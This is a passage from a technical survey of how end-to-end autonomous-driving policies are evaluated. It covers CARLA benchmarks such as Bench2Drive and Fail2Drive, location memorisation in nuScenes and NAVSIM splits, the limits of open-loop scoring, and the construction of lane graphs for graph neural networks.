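*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) splits the test into 220 short routes, each with a single event, such as a car cutting in or an obstacle to drive around. The routes cover 44 types of event, with five routes for each, and are typically about 150 metres long, according to *Expand-and-Prune* (2026). The main measures are the driving score and the success rate, which here counts only routes without an infraction. The short routes show which events a policy can handle, but they also raise the scores. TF++ scores 84.2 on Bench2Drive and less than 5 on the long routes through Town 13.

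Bench2Drive's official training data consist of 13,638 clips spread evenly over the same 44 types of event, 23 kinds of weather and 12 towns. The test may use new locations and new combinations of event and weather, but every type of event also appears in training. Bench2Drive is therefore close to a test of new routes in known towns, and a policy can do well by recognising an event and repeating the manoeuvre that solved it in training.

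Knowledge of the place alone is not enough to pass Bench2Drive. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a policy's live camera input with stored features from earlier drives at the same spot, which contain the road layout but not the current traffic. The policy still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with working cameras. The loss on Bench2Drive was much larger, which suggests that a policy there has to react to the traffic in front of it. The experiment does not test whether the policy could handle an unfamiliar type of event.

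The highest scores are now near the maximum. In November 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues reported a driving score of 97.71 and a success rate of 92.7% for *ROSE-Drive*. PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert with exact knowledge of the scene, scores 97.02 and 92.3%. On version 0.0.4 of the benchmark, which has 220 new routes with the same 44 types of event, ROSE-Drive scores 97.66. It combines a fixed driving model, AutoMoT, with programmed skills for tasks such as merging and passing obstacles. A small network takes images and text as input and proposes which task is needed.

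Learned models score lower without such help. AutoMoT alone reached 89.68 on the older routes and 84.32 on the new ones. AlignDrive led the public *Bench2Drive* list in June 2026 with 89.07. Differences of about a point mean little, because the same trained policy's score can vary by 1–2 points between runs, according to the *FAQ* for LEAD, another CARLA driving system.

Part of ROSE-Drive's score comes from practice on the benchmark, because Huang and colleagues used coding agents to revise its programmed skills after studying records of drives on some of the test routes. In a cleaner test, they froze the system before any work on version 0.0.4 and then ran it on all the new routes. With AutoMoT it scored 95.1, compared with 84.3 for AutoMoT alone. This is good evidence of transfer to new locations, though not to new types of event. On Longest6, a set of longer routes that they did not use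 in development, the final system scored 52 and AutoMoT alone scored 25.

### Fail2Drive: one change at a time

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a test with events that CARLA does not normally include. It has 200 short routes through Town 13, a 100-square-kilometre map with housing, industry and countryside. The routes form 100 pairs, and both routes in a pair have the same road and the same starting points and destinations for traffic. One is an ordinary CARLA drive, and the other introduces a single change from one of 17 new classes of scenario. The rules forbid training on the new routes, scenarios or objects.

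Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, running each with three random seeds. Six drive from camera images, and one of these, TF++, also uses a laser scanner. The seventh, PlanT 2.0, receives the true positions of objects from the simulator. The harmonic mean in the table combines driving score D and success rate S as 2DS/(D + S), which is low if either is low.

| Model | Success on ordinary routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall in success | Relative fall in harmonic mean |
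|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 17.6% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% | 23.1% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 25.0% |

On average, success fell by a relative 22.8%, or 15 percentage points, and the harmonic mean fell by a relative 16.3%. TCP is another weak policy with a small gap. Its harmonic mean fell by only 9.1%, but its driving score on the ordinary routes was just 24.7. TF++ had the best harmonic mean on the changed routes, 67.5.

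PlanT 2.0 had the best scores of the seven on the ordinary routes and the largest relative fall. Poor perception can't explain its losses, which are consistent with its developers' earlier finding that it relied on cues such as traffic cones.

The kind of change mattered far more than the choice of model. For the four strongest models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0), the harmonic mean fell by an average of 53.6% when the new event required unfamiliar behaviour, 33.6% when the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, 7.2% when it had to brake or stop for something unfamiliar, and about 4% when the change was irrelevant and the car only had to carry on.

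**Unfamiliar behaviour.** In one scenario, vehicles or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score, and TF++ lost 26.7%. In another, a wall stands across the road, usually with a picture of a road on it. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. The picture misled some of the camera models, but it can't have misled PlanT 2.0, which receives no images. In a third, pedestrians walk along the lane ahead. SimLingo, which can also describe its driving in words, often described itself as following a car or a cyclist, and it hit the pedestrians in 87% of the drives.

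The four models scored between 11 and 23 when they had to steer around unfamiliar objects blocking the lane, even though the objects were large and plainly visible. Gerstenecker and colleagues also removed parts of ordinary roadworks. Removing the main warning sign lowered TF++'s score from 33 to 0. Removing the cones lowered PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0, although the sign was still in its path. The models seem to have learned to change lanes for specific objects rather than for anything that blocks the lane.

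Models coped much better in tests of braking and stopping, where an animal replaced a pedestrian or stickers and snow partly covered a stop sign. HiP-AD and TF++ tended to react correctly to animals with long legs, such as deer, but to miss pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo still recognised the altered stop signs but stopped too far from the line, so its rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%.

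Most models had little trouble with irrelevant changes, such as roadworks on the other side of the road or a crowd on the pavement. The exception was PlanT 2.0, which swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that it could have passed safely. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo also drove about 10% more slowly on routes with such changes.

### What the pairs isolate

Both routes in a pair use the same road and traffic settings, so a sharp bend or busy junction affects both scores, and the difference between the scores comes from the change and from chance. Comparing Town 1 with Town 2 lacks this control because the buildings, junctions and route lengths all differ. To confirm that a careful driver could complete the changed routes, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite to handle them. The extended version succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones.

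The design also removes the effect of the road from the measured gap. A policy that drives badly at a five-way junction will do so on both routes of the pair, so the gap will not show it. A policy could have a gap of zero on Fail2Drive and still fail in every unfamiliar town. The seven models also had different training data, so Town 13 may have been new to some and familiar to others. Fail2Drive therefore provides strong evidence about shortcuts and unfamiliar events but almost none about unfamiliar road layouts, which road graphs are supposed to help with.

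The largest gap, the 53.6% fall in scenarios that demand unfamiliar behaviour, reflects both the novelty of the event and the extra difficulty of having any event at all. The ordinary routes paired with these scenarios lack the event that makes the behaviour necessary; a blocked road, for example, is paired with a clear one. The comparison is fairer for steering around obstacles, because the paired route contains a familiar obstacle.

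*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) raises the further objection that a driving score can't explain why two policies differ, even on a single event, because it combines whether a policy attempts a manoeuvre with whether it completes the manoeuvre without contact. The paper proposes varying one measured quantity, such as gap width, and recording both outcomes at each value. Researchers could do the same for roads by varying junction angle or lane width while keeping the traffic fixed.

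ROSE-Drive has since raised the scores on Fail2Drive, but its best results come from a version whose skills Huang and colleagues had revised using Fail2Drive routes. An earlier version, frozen before those revisions, raised AutoMoT's success rate from 64% to 82% and SimLingo's from 67% to 80%. These figures average the ordinary and changed routes, so they can't be used to work out how much the gap between the two kinds of route shrank.

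### A few built towns and real cities

When testing a policy on unfamiliar roads, the number of towns matters more than the number of routes. A hundred routes through Town 13 all sample the same designed town, so they can't show how much a policy's success would vary from town to town. Bench2Drive's training data cover only 12 towns, so holding out one or two towns leaves very few independent tests. Some researchers generate maps procedurally to get around this limit.

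In 2017, artists built both CARLA towns from the same library of 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models and 50 pedestrian models. The same basic controller drove all the other cars, following lanes, traffic lights and speed limits. A new CARLA town therefore doesn't normally bring new driving customs, such as the Pittsburgh left, and researchers who want to study customs have to program them, as Zhu and colleagues did. A small performance gap between two CARLA towns would be weak evidence of how well a model would handle a move between real cities where drivers behave differently.

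Rebuilding real places makes the roads and traffic more realistic. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that the hand-configured events in CARLA benchmarks may not resemble real traffic. They rebuilt 15 junctions from a Beijing test zone inside CARLA and filled them with 800 traffic scenes from roadside cameras. However, the other vehicles replay recorded paths and do not react if the policy brakes or swerves. All 15 junctions come from one city, so the benchmark can't show how driving changes between cities.

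Jaeger and colleagues defend simulators against the claim that they mislead researchers. Their main example is TF++'s predecessor, TransFuser, which was developed entirely on CARLA data. When the organisers of a 2024 competition rebuilt it for NAVSIM, which uses real camera images, it beat most of the 463 entries. This shows that a network design can carry over from CARLA to real images after retraining, but not that a policy trained in CARLA would drive well in a real city. Jaeger and colleagues knew of no convincing public demonstration of that at the time.

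Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. It may not even be necessary, since a policy trained on real recordings could fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial. The specific failures are more informative than the size of the gap. Developers can test whether a real car also ignores a visible obstacle once the cones are removed, but a 23% fall in success among CARLA-trained models is not an estimate of how much worse a car would perform after moving from Boston to Singapore.

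## Tests on recorded driving split by place

Unlike the CARLA tests, recorded driving includes real streets and drivers with local habits. But it can test how a policy handles unfamiliar roads only if researchers keep some places out of training. The standard versions of the most popular datasets instead hold out some drives and keep other drives along the same streets in the training data.

### Held-out drives on familiar streets

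Dataset designers had a good reason to split by drive. If they had scattered the moments of each drive at random, the same parked van could appear in a training image and, half a second later, in a test image, and a vehicle detector would get credit for remembering it. Keeping each drive whole mostly prevents this, because the traffic has changed by the next drive. But the lanes, kerbs and buildings stay the same, and the recording cars pass them many times because the recorded areas are small. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* puts nuScenes at about 5 square kilometres and Argoverse 2, which covers six American cities, at 17.

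Suppose a car records one moment every 20 metres along a street on Monday, from 0 to 180 metres. On Thursday it records the same street every 20 metres from 4 to 184 metres. A test moment counts as overlapping if any training moment lies within 5 metres of it. If Monday's drive is the training set and Thursday's is the test set, all ten test moments overlap, because each is 4 metres from a training moment.

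If the street is instead split by place, with everything before the 102-metre mark in the training set, the test set has nine moments, four from Monday and five from Thursday. Only the one at 104 metres, just past the border, overlaps with the training set, because Monday's car recorded a training moment at 100 metres. The overlap falls from 100% to 11%.

The 5-metre rule is a crude test of overlap with the training data. A car two lanes away from a training position sees the same buildings but may not count as overlapping, while a car that crosses that position at a right angle counts despite its different view.

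### The discovery in map prediction

The problem first became prominent in online map estimation, where a model draws the surrounding lanes and road edges from the car's own sensors. Lanes and road edges stay the same between drives, so a model can score well by recognising a place from its training data and reproducing the map it learned there.

In *StreamMapNet* (2023), Yuan, Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between training and validation sets by area, counting all ground within 30 metres of the car. In nuScenes, 85% of the validation area (0.79 of 0.92 square kilometres) also appeared in the training set. In Argoverse 2, the share was 54%. For nuScenes, they adopted a split by district that two other researchers had proposed in 2020, which reduced the overlap to 11%. For Argoverse 2, they made a new split with no overlap.

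Scores on nuScenes roughly halved when the data was split by place. Mean average precision fell from 62.9 to 33.9 for StreamMapNet, which Yuan and colleagues developed, from 48.7 to 20.9 for MapTR, and from 40.9 to 18.0 for VectorMapNet. For each split, they retrained the model or used a version already trained on that split, so both the training data and the test scenes differed between the two scores.

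In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, released later in 2023 and published at a conference in 2024, Adam Lilja and colleagues measured overlap by counting samples rather than area. In nuScenes, 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. The shares in Argoverse 2 were 45.0% and 41.9%. They then drew new splits by hand, giving each set a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas, and of weather and time of day where the dataset recorded them. The overlap fell to about 1% in nuScenes and to zero in Argoverse 2.

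These are the results for MapTRv2, the camera model that they single out as the best on nuScenes:

| Test | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| New districts (near extrapolation) | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| New cities (far extrapolation, average of several splits) | 21.4 | 45.5 |

The Argoverse 2 column is the better guide to the effect of a new city, because the "far" splits of nuScenes keep part of Singapore in training. In Argoverse 2, scores fell by about 10 points in new districts and by about 10 more in new cities. The first drop was much larger in nuScenes, which is consistent with its greater overlap and smaller area.

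A further experiment separates the effect of more data from the effect of more places. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many moments from the same nuScenes drives. Its validation score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the disjoint split. Adding the validation districts enlarged the training data by only about a fifth but raised the score on the disjoint test set by 2.5 points.

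The paper's clearest example of memorisation is a hidden side road that MapTR drew after training on the original split. The model also drew the lane divider on the opposite carriageway, which was behind trucks and barriers. MapTR uses only the current images, so it could not have relied on an earlier view of these features. It drew neither after training on the disjoint split.

A model can correctly guess hidden parts of a road without having memorised them. Lilja and colleagues note that it may infer an invisible lane divider from the width of the road or from how annotators usually label such roads. A correct guess about an entire hidden side road is harder to explain this way.

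A disjoint split can also test a model on unfamiliar road shapes and unfamiliar buildings at the same time. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) separates the two by measuring each test scene's distance d to the nearest training scene and the mismatch s between the test scene's map and the most similar training map. On the original nuScenes split, d and s have a correlation of 0.72, so scenes farther from the training data also tend to have less familiar roads.

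They therefore select near and far scenes whose values of s have almost the same distribution. If M is the median error in the shapes of the predicted lines, their score for remembering places is

(M_far − M_near) / M_near.

The first score is zero if the model does equally well near its training data and far from it, on roads of similar shape. The second score uses only the far scenes and measures how quickly M rises as s increases. This is closer to what a road graph is supposed to improve, because it measures the effect of unfamiliar layouts rather than unfamiliar buildings.

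Researchers have partly adopted geographically disjoint splits. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the near-extrapolation split by default, while *ReSMap* (2026) still reports a score of 84.9 on the original nuScenes split alongside a score on a disjoint split. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces the KITScenes dataset, which has no map overlap between its sets. Its creators also withhold the test maps so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

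### Does remembering a place improve driving scores?

A driving policy outputs a path, so remembering the map may not raise its score. Löwens and colleagues tested this in August 2026. They trained DrivoR, a camera-only policy, without Pittsburgh data and tested it on the Pittsburgh scenes of NAVSIMv2, the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark. It scored 42.7, compared with 39.0 when Pittsburgh was in the training data. On Bench2Drive, leaving out Towns 11 and 13 barely changed its driving score there (61.2 against 61.0). They concluded that memory of the test locations was unlikely to be the main reason for high scores.

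Poh, Rösch and Stiller reached a different conclusion about NAVSIMv1, the original version, in *Don't Test Where You Trained* (November 2026). NAVSIMv1 scores plans from 0 to 100, and a plan that leaves the drivable area or causes a collision generally gets zero. Its scenes come from nuPlan's four cities, and 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

Poh and colleagues assigned whole districts to the training, validation or test set, so that every set includes all four cities. They also distributed junctions, motorways, roundabouts and drop-off zones across the sets. Only 0.2% of the new test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They could not keep the original mix of cities. Las Vegas's share of the test scenes rises from 33.5% to 55.6%, and Singapore's share of the training data rises from 6.1% to 9.4%.

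Each model was trained once on the original split and once on the new one. Each version was first tested on its own split's test set, as in a published benchmark. Both were then tested on the same 7,941 scenes, which were in neither version's training data. The original split's training data often included other drives through the same places, whereas the new split's did not.

| Model | Own test: original split | Own test: new split | Same scenes: original split | Same scenes: new split | Fall on same scenes |
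|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and laser scanner) | 87.7 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.1 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no view of the road) | 64.9 | 67.2 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Scoring each version on its own test hides most of the loss. Latent TransFuser appears to lose only 0.3 points, and Ego-MLP gains. Ego-MLP plans from the car's own movement and cannot recognise a place, so its gain must come from the different mix of scenes. On the same scenes it loses 1.5 points, a rough estimate of the effect of changing the training data, apart from memory of places. Subtracting this from the other models' losses leaves about 2 to 4.6 points, a modest share of the total score but enough to reorder closely matched models on a leaderboard.

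The models lost points at places they had seen in the original split's training drives, with little or no loss elsewhere, which is the best evidence that memory causes the loss. Poh and colleagues divided the 7,941 scenes according to whether a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres in nearly the same direction. When trained on the new split instead, DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at places with such a drive and 0.7 points elsewhere, the latter too little to distinguish from zero. DrivoR lost 4.0 and 0.3 points respectively. Latent TransFuser lost 5.0 points at places with a training drive but gained 2.8 at the others, and that gain came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

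DiffusionDrive's score improved almost as much when its training data included the test location as when it included the test scene itself. On scenes that were in the original version's training data but not the new version's, the two versions' scores differed by about 7 points.

In one Boston scene, for example, the car has to cross a wide junction with no lane markings, and all the training drives there took the same path. After training on the original split, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser both followed that path. After training on the new split, Latent TransFuser turned right and drove off the road, while DiffusionDrive drifted to the left.

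Most of the loss comes from plans that score zero. The share of zero scores rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, and the remaining scenes lost at most 1.4 points on average. Some plans fail by a small margin. On one street in Pittsburgh, two models planned a path only a few decimetres too far left, and their scores fell from 98 to 0. About half of DrivoR's loss comes from plans that leave the road by less than half a metre, while almost half of DiffusionDrive's comes from larger departures.

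DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also learn to predict a map during training, which might have taught them to memorise places. When Poh and colleagues removed that part of the training, DiffusionDrive's drop in score hardly changed (from 5.6 points to 5.5), while Latent TransFuser's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR's score also drops, although it never learns to predict a map.

The predicted maps still give direct evidence of recall. Cameras cannot see about 65% of the mapped area. Poh and colleagues scored the predicted road by dividing the area where it overlaps the true road by the total area the two cover. Trained on the original split, DiffusionDrive scored 0.65 in this hidden area and 0.66 in the visible area. Trained on the new split, it scored 0.48 in the hidden area and 0.54 in the visible area.

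The four models ranked the same on both splits, but the gaps between their scores changed. On the same scenes, DiffusionDrive's lead over Latent TransFuser shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, while DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3. The unchanged ranking is weak evidence that rankings hold in general, because only four models were compared and their scores were far apart. Lilja and colleagues also found that the ranking of map models stayed largely the same, but some design choices that had looked helpful on the original split made little difference on the disjoint one.

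Poh and colleagues then repeated the Pittsburgh experiment on NAVSIMv1. Without Pittsburgh in training, DiffusionDrive's score on the Pittsburgh scenes fell from 85.8 to 75.0, and Latent TransFuser's fell from 79.4 to 68.8. Both models lost less than one point in the other cities. On the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv2, their Pittsburgh scores fell further, by 19.4 and 15.9 points.

Two differences might explain why Löwens and colleagues found no loss. First, they tested only DrivoR, which Poh and colleagues did not retrain without Pittsburgh. But DrivoR's score fell on the new NAVSIMv1 split, so the model is unlikely to be immune to the effect. Second, Löwens and colleagues' NAVSIMv2 score includes a second stage, in which computer-generated images place the car away from its recorded path. Having memorised the usual path through a junction may help less from there, although nobody has tested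 this directly. For scores on recorded scenes, the same-scene comparison is the stronger evidence.

On nuScenes, Poh and colleagues tested SparseDrive, a model that detects objects, draws a map and plans a path. On the disjoint split, its map score fell from 55.1 to 22.3, its average L2 error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Memory may not explain all of the tenfold rise in collisions, because the two splits use different test scenes. SparseDrive's score for detecting vehicles and other objects also fell, from 0.418 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 1. Either the new test scenes are harder, or familiar surroundings also help the model detect objects.

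### What each way of splitting measures

Holding out districts tests whether a policy can handle new streets in a city included in its training data, as when an operator extends its service area. The main confound is difficulty, because one district may have more roundabouts or narrower lanes than another. Testing two versions of a model on the same scenes controls for this, though their training data still differ. The held-out district may also closely resemble the training districts.

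Leaving out one city at a time more closely matches the situation of an operator that already drives in several cities and wants to add another. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* averages over several such splits because the result depends heavily on which cities are left out. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2's score varied from 40.5 to 48.8 across the splits. This is partly because some cities supply much more data than others. Miami and Pittsburgh each supply about 35% of Argoverse 2, so leaving out either one leaves much less data for training. A city can also be unusual, as Singapore is in *To Route or to Adapt?* because its traffic drives on the left.

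Training in one city and testing in another shows how far narrow experience carries. It is a harsher test than leaving one city out, because the policy has seen only one set of local roads and habits. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, ran it in both directions with two camera models:

| Model | Boston to Singapore: L2 error | Boston to Singapore: collision rate | Singapore to Boston: L2 error | Singapore to Boston: collision rate |
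|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 1.25 m | 0.43% | 1.16 m | 0.22% |
| SparseDrive | 0.90 m | 0.17% | 1.01 m | 0.24% |

VAD did worse when moving to Singapore, and SparseDrive did worse when moving to Boston, so neither direction is harder for every model. The table does not give a generalisation gap, which requires each model's score in its own training city. A model trained in the test city, like the Boston and Singapore policies of Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, would also help by showing how difficult the test scenes are.

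Unequal data also affect this design. Singapore supplies 12,435 of the 28,130 nuScenes training samples in *CityGen* (2026), so a model trained only there has fewer examples than one trained only in Boston. Feng and colleagues avoided this by taking equal samples from each nuPlan city.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows that the choice of district within one city can change a policy's measured collision rate about fivefold. SparseDrive, trained only on Boston, had an L2 error of 0.61 metres and a collision rate of 0.01% there. In Singapore, its collision rate was 0.10% in Queenstown, 0.45% in One-North and 0.51% in Holland Village.

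The Boston figure probably overstates how well the model performs on new streets in the same city. If it comes from the standard nuScenes validation scenes, it was measured mostly on streets that also appear in the training data. The difference between Boston and Singapore would then combine the effect of moving to streets outside the training data with the effect of changing city. A cleaner experiment would test the Boston model on Boston streets from its training data, on held-out Boston streets and in Singapore.

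A cross-dataset test trains a model on one organisation's recordings and evaluates it on another's. This shows whether the model can handle a different recording system as well as different roads. But the datasets also describe roads differently. Feng and colleagues report that points along a lane are about 1 metre apart in nuScenes and 0.5 metres in Waymo's data. They resampled both to 0.5 metres, but resampling cannot correct an annotator's mistake or restore a curve that the coarser map had cut short.

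Differences between recording systems may matter less than expected, at least for predicting traffic. When Feng and colleagues trained their smaller model on one dataset at a time, using equal amounts of data, its error on another dataset averaged 56% higher than that of a model trained on that other dataset. In their test across nuPlan cities, where the recording system stayed the same, the average increase was 64%. The comparison is rough, because the models in the first test had three times as much training data, and two of the three datasets cover at least six cities.

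Different datasets can cover the same streets. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that nuScenes and nuPlan share city maps, and trains only on nuPlan's Pittsburgh data to avoid overlap. *SV-WAM* (2026) trains on NAVSIM, whose scenes come from nuPlan, and tests zero-shot on nuScenes. Both datasets include Boston and Singapore, so the model may have trained on some of the test streets. Datasets can also differ greatly in size. *TerraZero* (2026) compares about 262,000 nuPlan scenarios with maps of five CARLA towns.

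Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Yasarla and colleagues note that earlier studies computed collision rates with different grid sizes and did not always remove invalid frames, so they used a standardised method. For SparseDrive's transfer from Boston to Singapore, they report an L2 error of 0.90 metres, which is lower than the error in any of the three districts in *Coordinating Perception and Planning*.

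### What open-loop scores miss

Almost all the driving results above are open-loop. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes the usual collision check, in which the tester places a box the size of the car at each planned position and checks whether it touches the recorded box of a vehicle or pedestrian. The other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. A plan that stops sooner than the human driver did can therefore count as a collision with a car that would have braked, and a plan that would have startled another driver may pass.

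L2 error penalises any difference from the human driver, even a safe one. At an unfamiliar junction with two suitable lanes, a policy has a large error if it chooses the lane the human didn't take. A remembered path has a low error because it is close to the one a human took at the same place.

A comparison by Löwens and colleagues shows how much an open-loop score can miss. In RealEngine, a simulator that recreates recorded scenes, they compared DrivoR with their version of it, which uses stored features instead of live images. In open loop, their version scored 87.1 and DrivoR 86.6. When the simulated car carried out the plans, the scores were 72.3 and 88.2. In a separate test with extra road users, they were 28.1 and 53.8. The first comparison used only 14 scenes and the test with extra road users only 21, but the difference is large. Knowing the place was enough to make a good plan from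 a recorded moment, but it was much less useful once the car had to continue from where its own earlier decisions had taken it.

Open-loop tests do not always understate the loss in a new city. *Towards learning-based planning* ran open-loop and closed-loop tests in all four nuPlan cities on a learned planner trained only in Las Vegas. Outside Las Vegas, the planner's open-loop score fell by 53.8%. Its closed-loop score fell by 35.1% when the other vehicles replayed their recordings and by 41.5% when they reacted. The open-loop and closed-loop scores differed by 37.3% in Las Vegas but by only 16.3% in the other cities, which suggests that some of the planner's open-loop advantage in Las Vegas did not help it drive. Poh and colleagues ran only open-loop tests, so the size of the memory effect in closed loop is still unknown.

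## How a road is turned into a graph that a network can read

A camera policy that has learned to recognise a junction by its shopfronts cannot use that knowledge in a new district. A road graph leaves out the shopfronts and represents the road as pieces of lane and the links between them. Two junctions with the same lanes then give the policy the same input, provided the designer does not include information that identifies the place, such as map coordinates. The construction below assumes that a map supplies the lanes. In an unmapped place, the car would first have to estimate them from its sensors.

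### Three descriptions of one T-junction

Suppose a two-lane, one-way street runs east, and a single-lane, one-way side street leaves it to the south. Drivers turn into the side street from the right-hand lane. Positions are in metres, with x pointing east and y pointing north. The centre of the right-hand lane is at y = 0 and the centre of the left-hand lane is at y = 3.

A top-view image shows this junction as coloured pixels. *VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compares its network with one that takes such images as input. Each image had 400 × 400 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 480,000 numbers. On the paper's in-house dataset, a pixel covered 0.25 metres, so a 3-metre lane would be 12 pixels wide. With 1-metre pixels, the lane would be 3 pixels wide, and the error in predicting a vehicle's position three seconds ahead rose from 1.16 to 1.32 metres.

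Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lane Graph Representations for Motion Forecasting*, describe two problems that finer pixels do not solve. An image network works on square patches, while a lane is long and narrow, so a patch large enough to follow the lane also takes in a lot of irrelevant ground beside it. Two adjacent lanes are equally close in the image whether their traffic runs the same way or in opposite directions, although this difference greatly affects how their vehicles interact.

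A list of lane lines is much shorter. Cutting the lane centres of the T-junction into six straight pieces and recording where each one starts and ends takes 24 numbers. But the list does not record that a car can drive from piece 1 to piece 4, so the network has to infer this from piece 1 ending where piece 4 starts. It cannot infer from the coordinates whether a driver may legally change lanes.

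A road graph keeps the list and adds the links:

| Piece | Start and end | Successors | Predecessor | Left neighbour | Right neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right lane, before the junction | (0, 0) to (10, 0) | 3, 4 | – | 2 | – |
| 2: left lane, before the junction | (0, 3) to (10, 3) | 5 | – | – | 1 |
| 3: right lane, straight on | (10, 0) to (20, 0) | – | 1 | 5 | – |
| 4: right turn | (10, 0) to (17, −7) | 6 | 1 | – | – |
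| 5: left lane, straight on | (10, 3) to (20, 3) | – | 2 | – | 3 |
| 6: side street | (17, −7) to (17, −25) | – | 4 | – | – |

### Nodes, links and vehicles

Each piece of lane in the table is a node, and each link is an edge with a type. A successor is a piece that a car can drive onto next. Piece 1 has two successors because a driver there can go straight on or turn. A predecessor link is a successor link in reverse. In Liang and colleagues' graph, left and right neighbours are lanes that a driver may enter without breaking a traffic rule, so a solid line between the two lanes would remove the neighbour links without changing any coordinates.

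The network reads each type of link as a square matrix of zeros and ones, called an adjacency matrix. In the successor matrix for the T-junction, A_suc, row 1 has a 1 in columns 3 and 4, row 2 has a 1 in column 5, and row 4 has a 1 in column 6. All other entries are zero.

Designers differ in how finely they divide the road and which links they add. Liang and colleagues turn each straight segment between two consecutive points on the map's lane centreline into a node. *GoRela* (Cui, Casas and colleagues, 2022) places a node about every 3 metres in cities and every 10 metres on motorways, and records its length, width, curvature, speed limit and type of lane marking. It also places nodes on pedestrian crossings. A "conflict" link joins two nodes less than 2.5 metres apart if they belong to different lanes or crossings, so the graph shows where a crossing cuts a lane.

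Researchers can build such graphs with CommonRoad-Geometric, a Python library that Meyer, Brenner and colleagues (2023) released in *Geometric Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*. It turns recorded or simulated traffic into graphs for standard graph-network software. The nodes are lanelets, pieces of lane with a left and a right boundary, and users can split long lanelets into pieces of at most 20 metres, for example. The library offers the four link types in the table and three more: merging (two lanelets share a successor), diverging (they share a predecessor) and conflicting (they cross). Pieces 3 and 4 of the T-junction would have a diverging link because both follow piece 1.

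Meyer and colleagues demonstrated the library with a network that predicts how vehicles move over the next second. Its average error was 0.11 metres in Singapore, 0.14 in Boston and 0.22 in Pittsburgh. They trained and validated each version in the same city, so these figures don't measure how well a network trained in one city works in another.

The graph also has to show where the vehicles are. Suppose a car's centre is at (6, −0.5) and the car points 5° to the left of the lane's direction. CommonRoad-Geometric links the car to piece 1 and stores its position relative to that piece. The car is 2.0 metres from the left boundary and 1.0 metre from the right one, so its offset from the centre is half the difference, 0.5 metres. Its heading differs from the lane's by 5°, and it has covered 6 metres of the piece, or 0.6 of its length. A car in the same position on any other straight piece of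 lane, 10 metres long and 3 metres wide, would have the same numbers, even in a different city.

By default, such rules assign a car to the lane that contains its centre. CommonRoad-Geometric can instead link a car to every lanelet its body touches, so a car halfway through a lane change is linked to both lanes. Liang and colleagues let a vehicle send information to all lane nodes within 7 metres, which in the example means pieces 1 and 2. Cui and colleagues link each vehicle only to the nearest node.

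### A graph of vehicles only

Some papers on driving with graph neural networks use a graph that doesn't include the road. *Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning for Behavior Generation in Semantic Environments* (Hart and Knoll, 2020) makes each vehicle a node, with its position and velocity as features, and links it to its three nearest vehicles. Each link holds the distances between the two vehicles along x and y. The policy learned to change lanes on a simulated motorway, where the road is always the same, so there is little need to describe it.

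A vehicle graph omits the road layout, which matters most at a junction. Two cars 3 metres apart have the same link whether they travel side by side in the same direction or pass each other in opposite directions on either side of a barrier. Their velocities distinguish the two cases only while the cars are moving. Good results with a vehicle graph therefore don't show that a policy can handle new road layouts.

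*Deep Occupancy-Predictive Representations for Autonomous Driving* (Meyer, Peiss and Althoff, 2023) takes the opposite approach. Its graph, built with CommonRoad-Geometric, has no direct links between vehicles, so one vehicle can affect the driving agent's representation of another only through the lanes that connect them. Each vehicle passes its features to the lanelet it occupies, the lanelets pass information along the road network, and the agent reads the lanelets on its planned route.

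### One round of messages

A graph neural network updates each node's features using those of its neighbours. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) gives the general rule in three steps. Let hᵢ be the list of features at node i.

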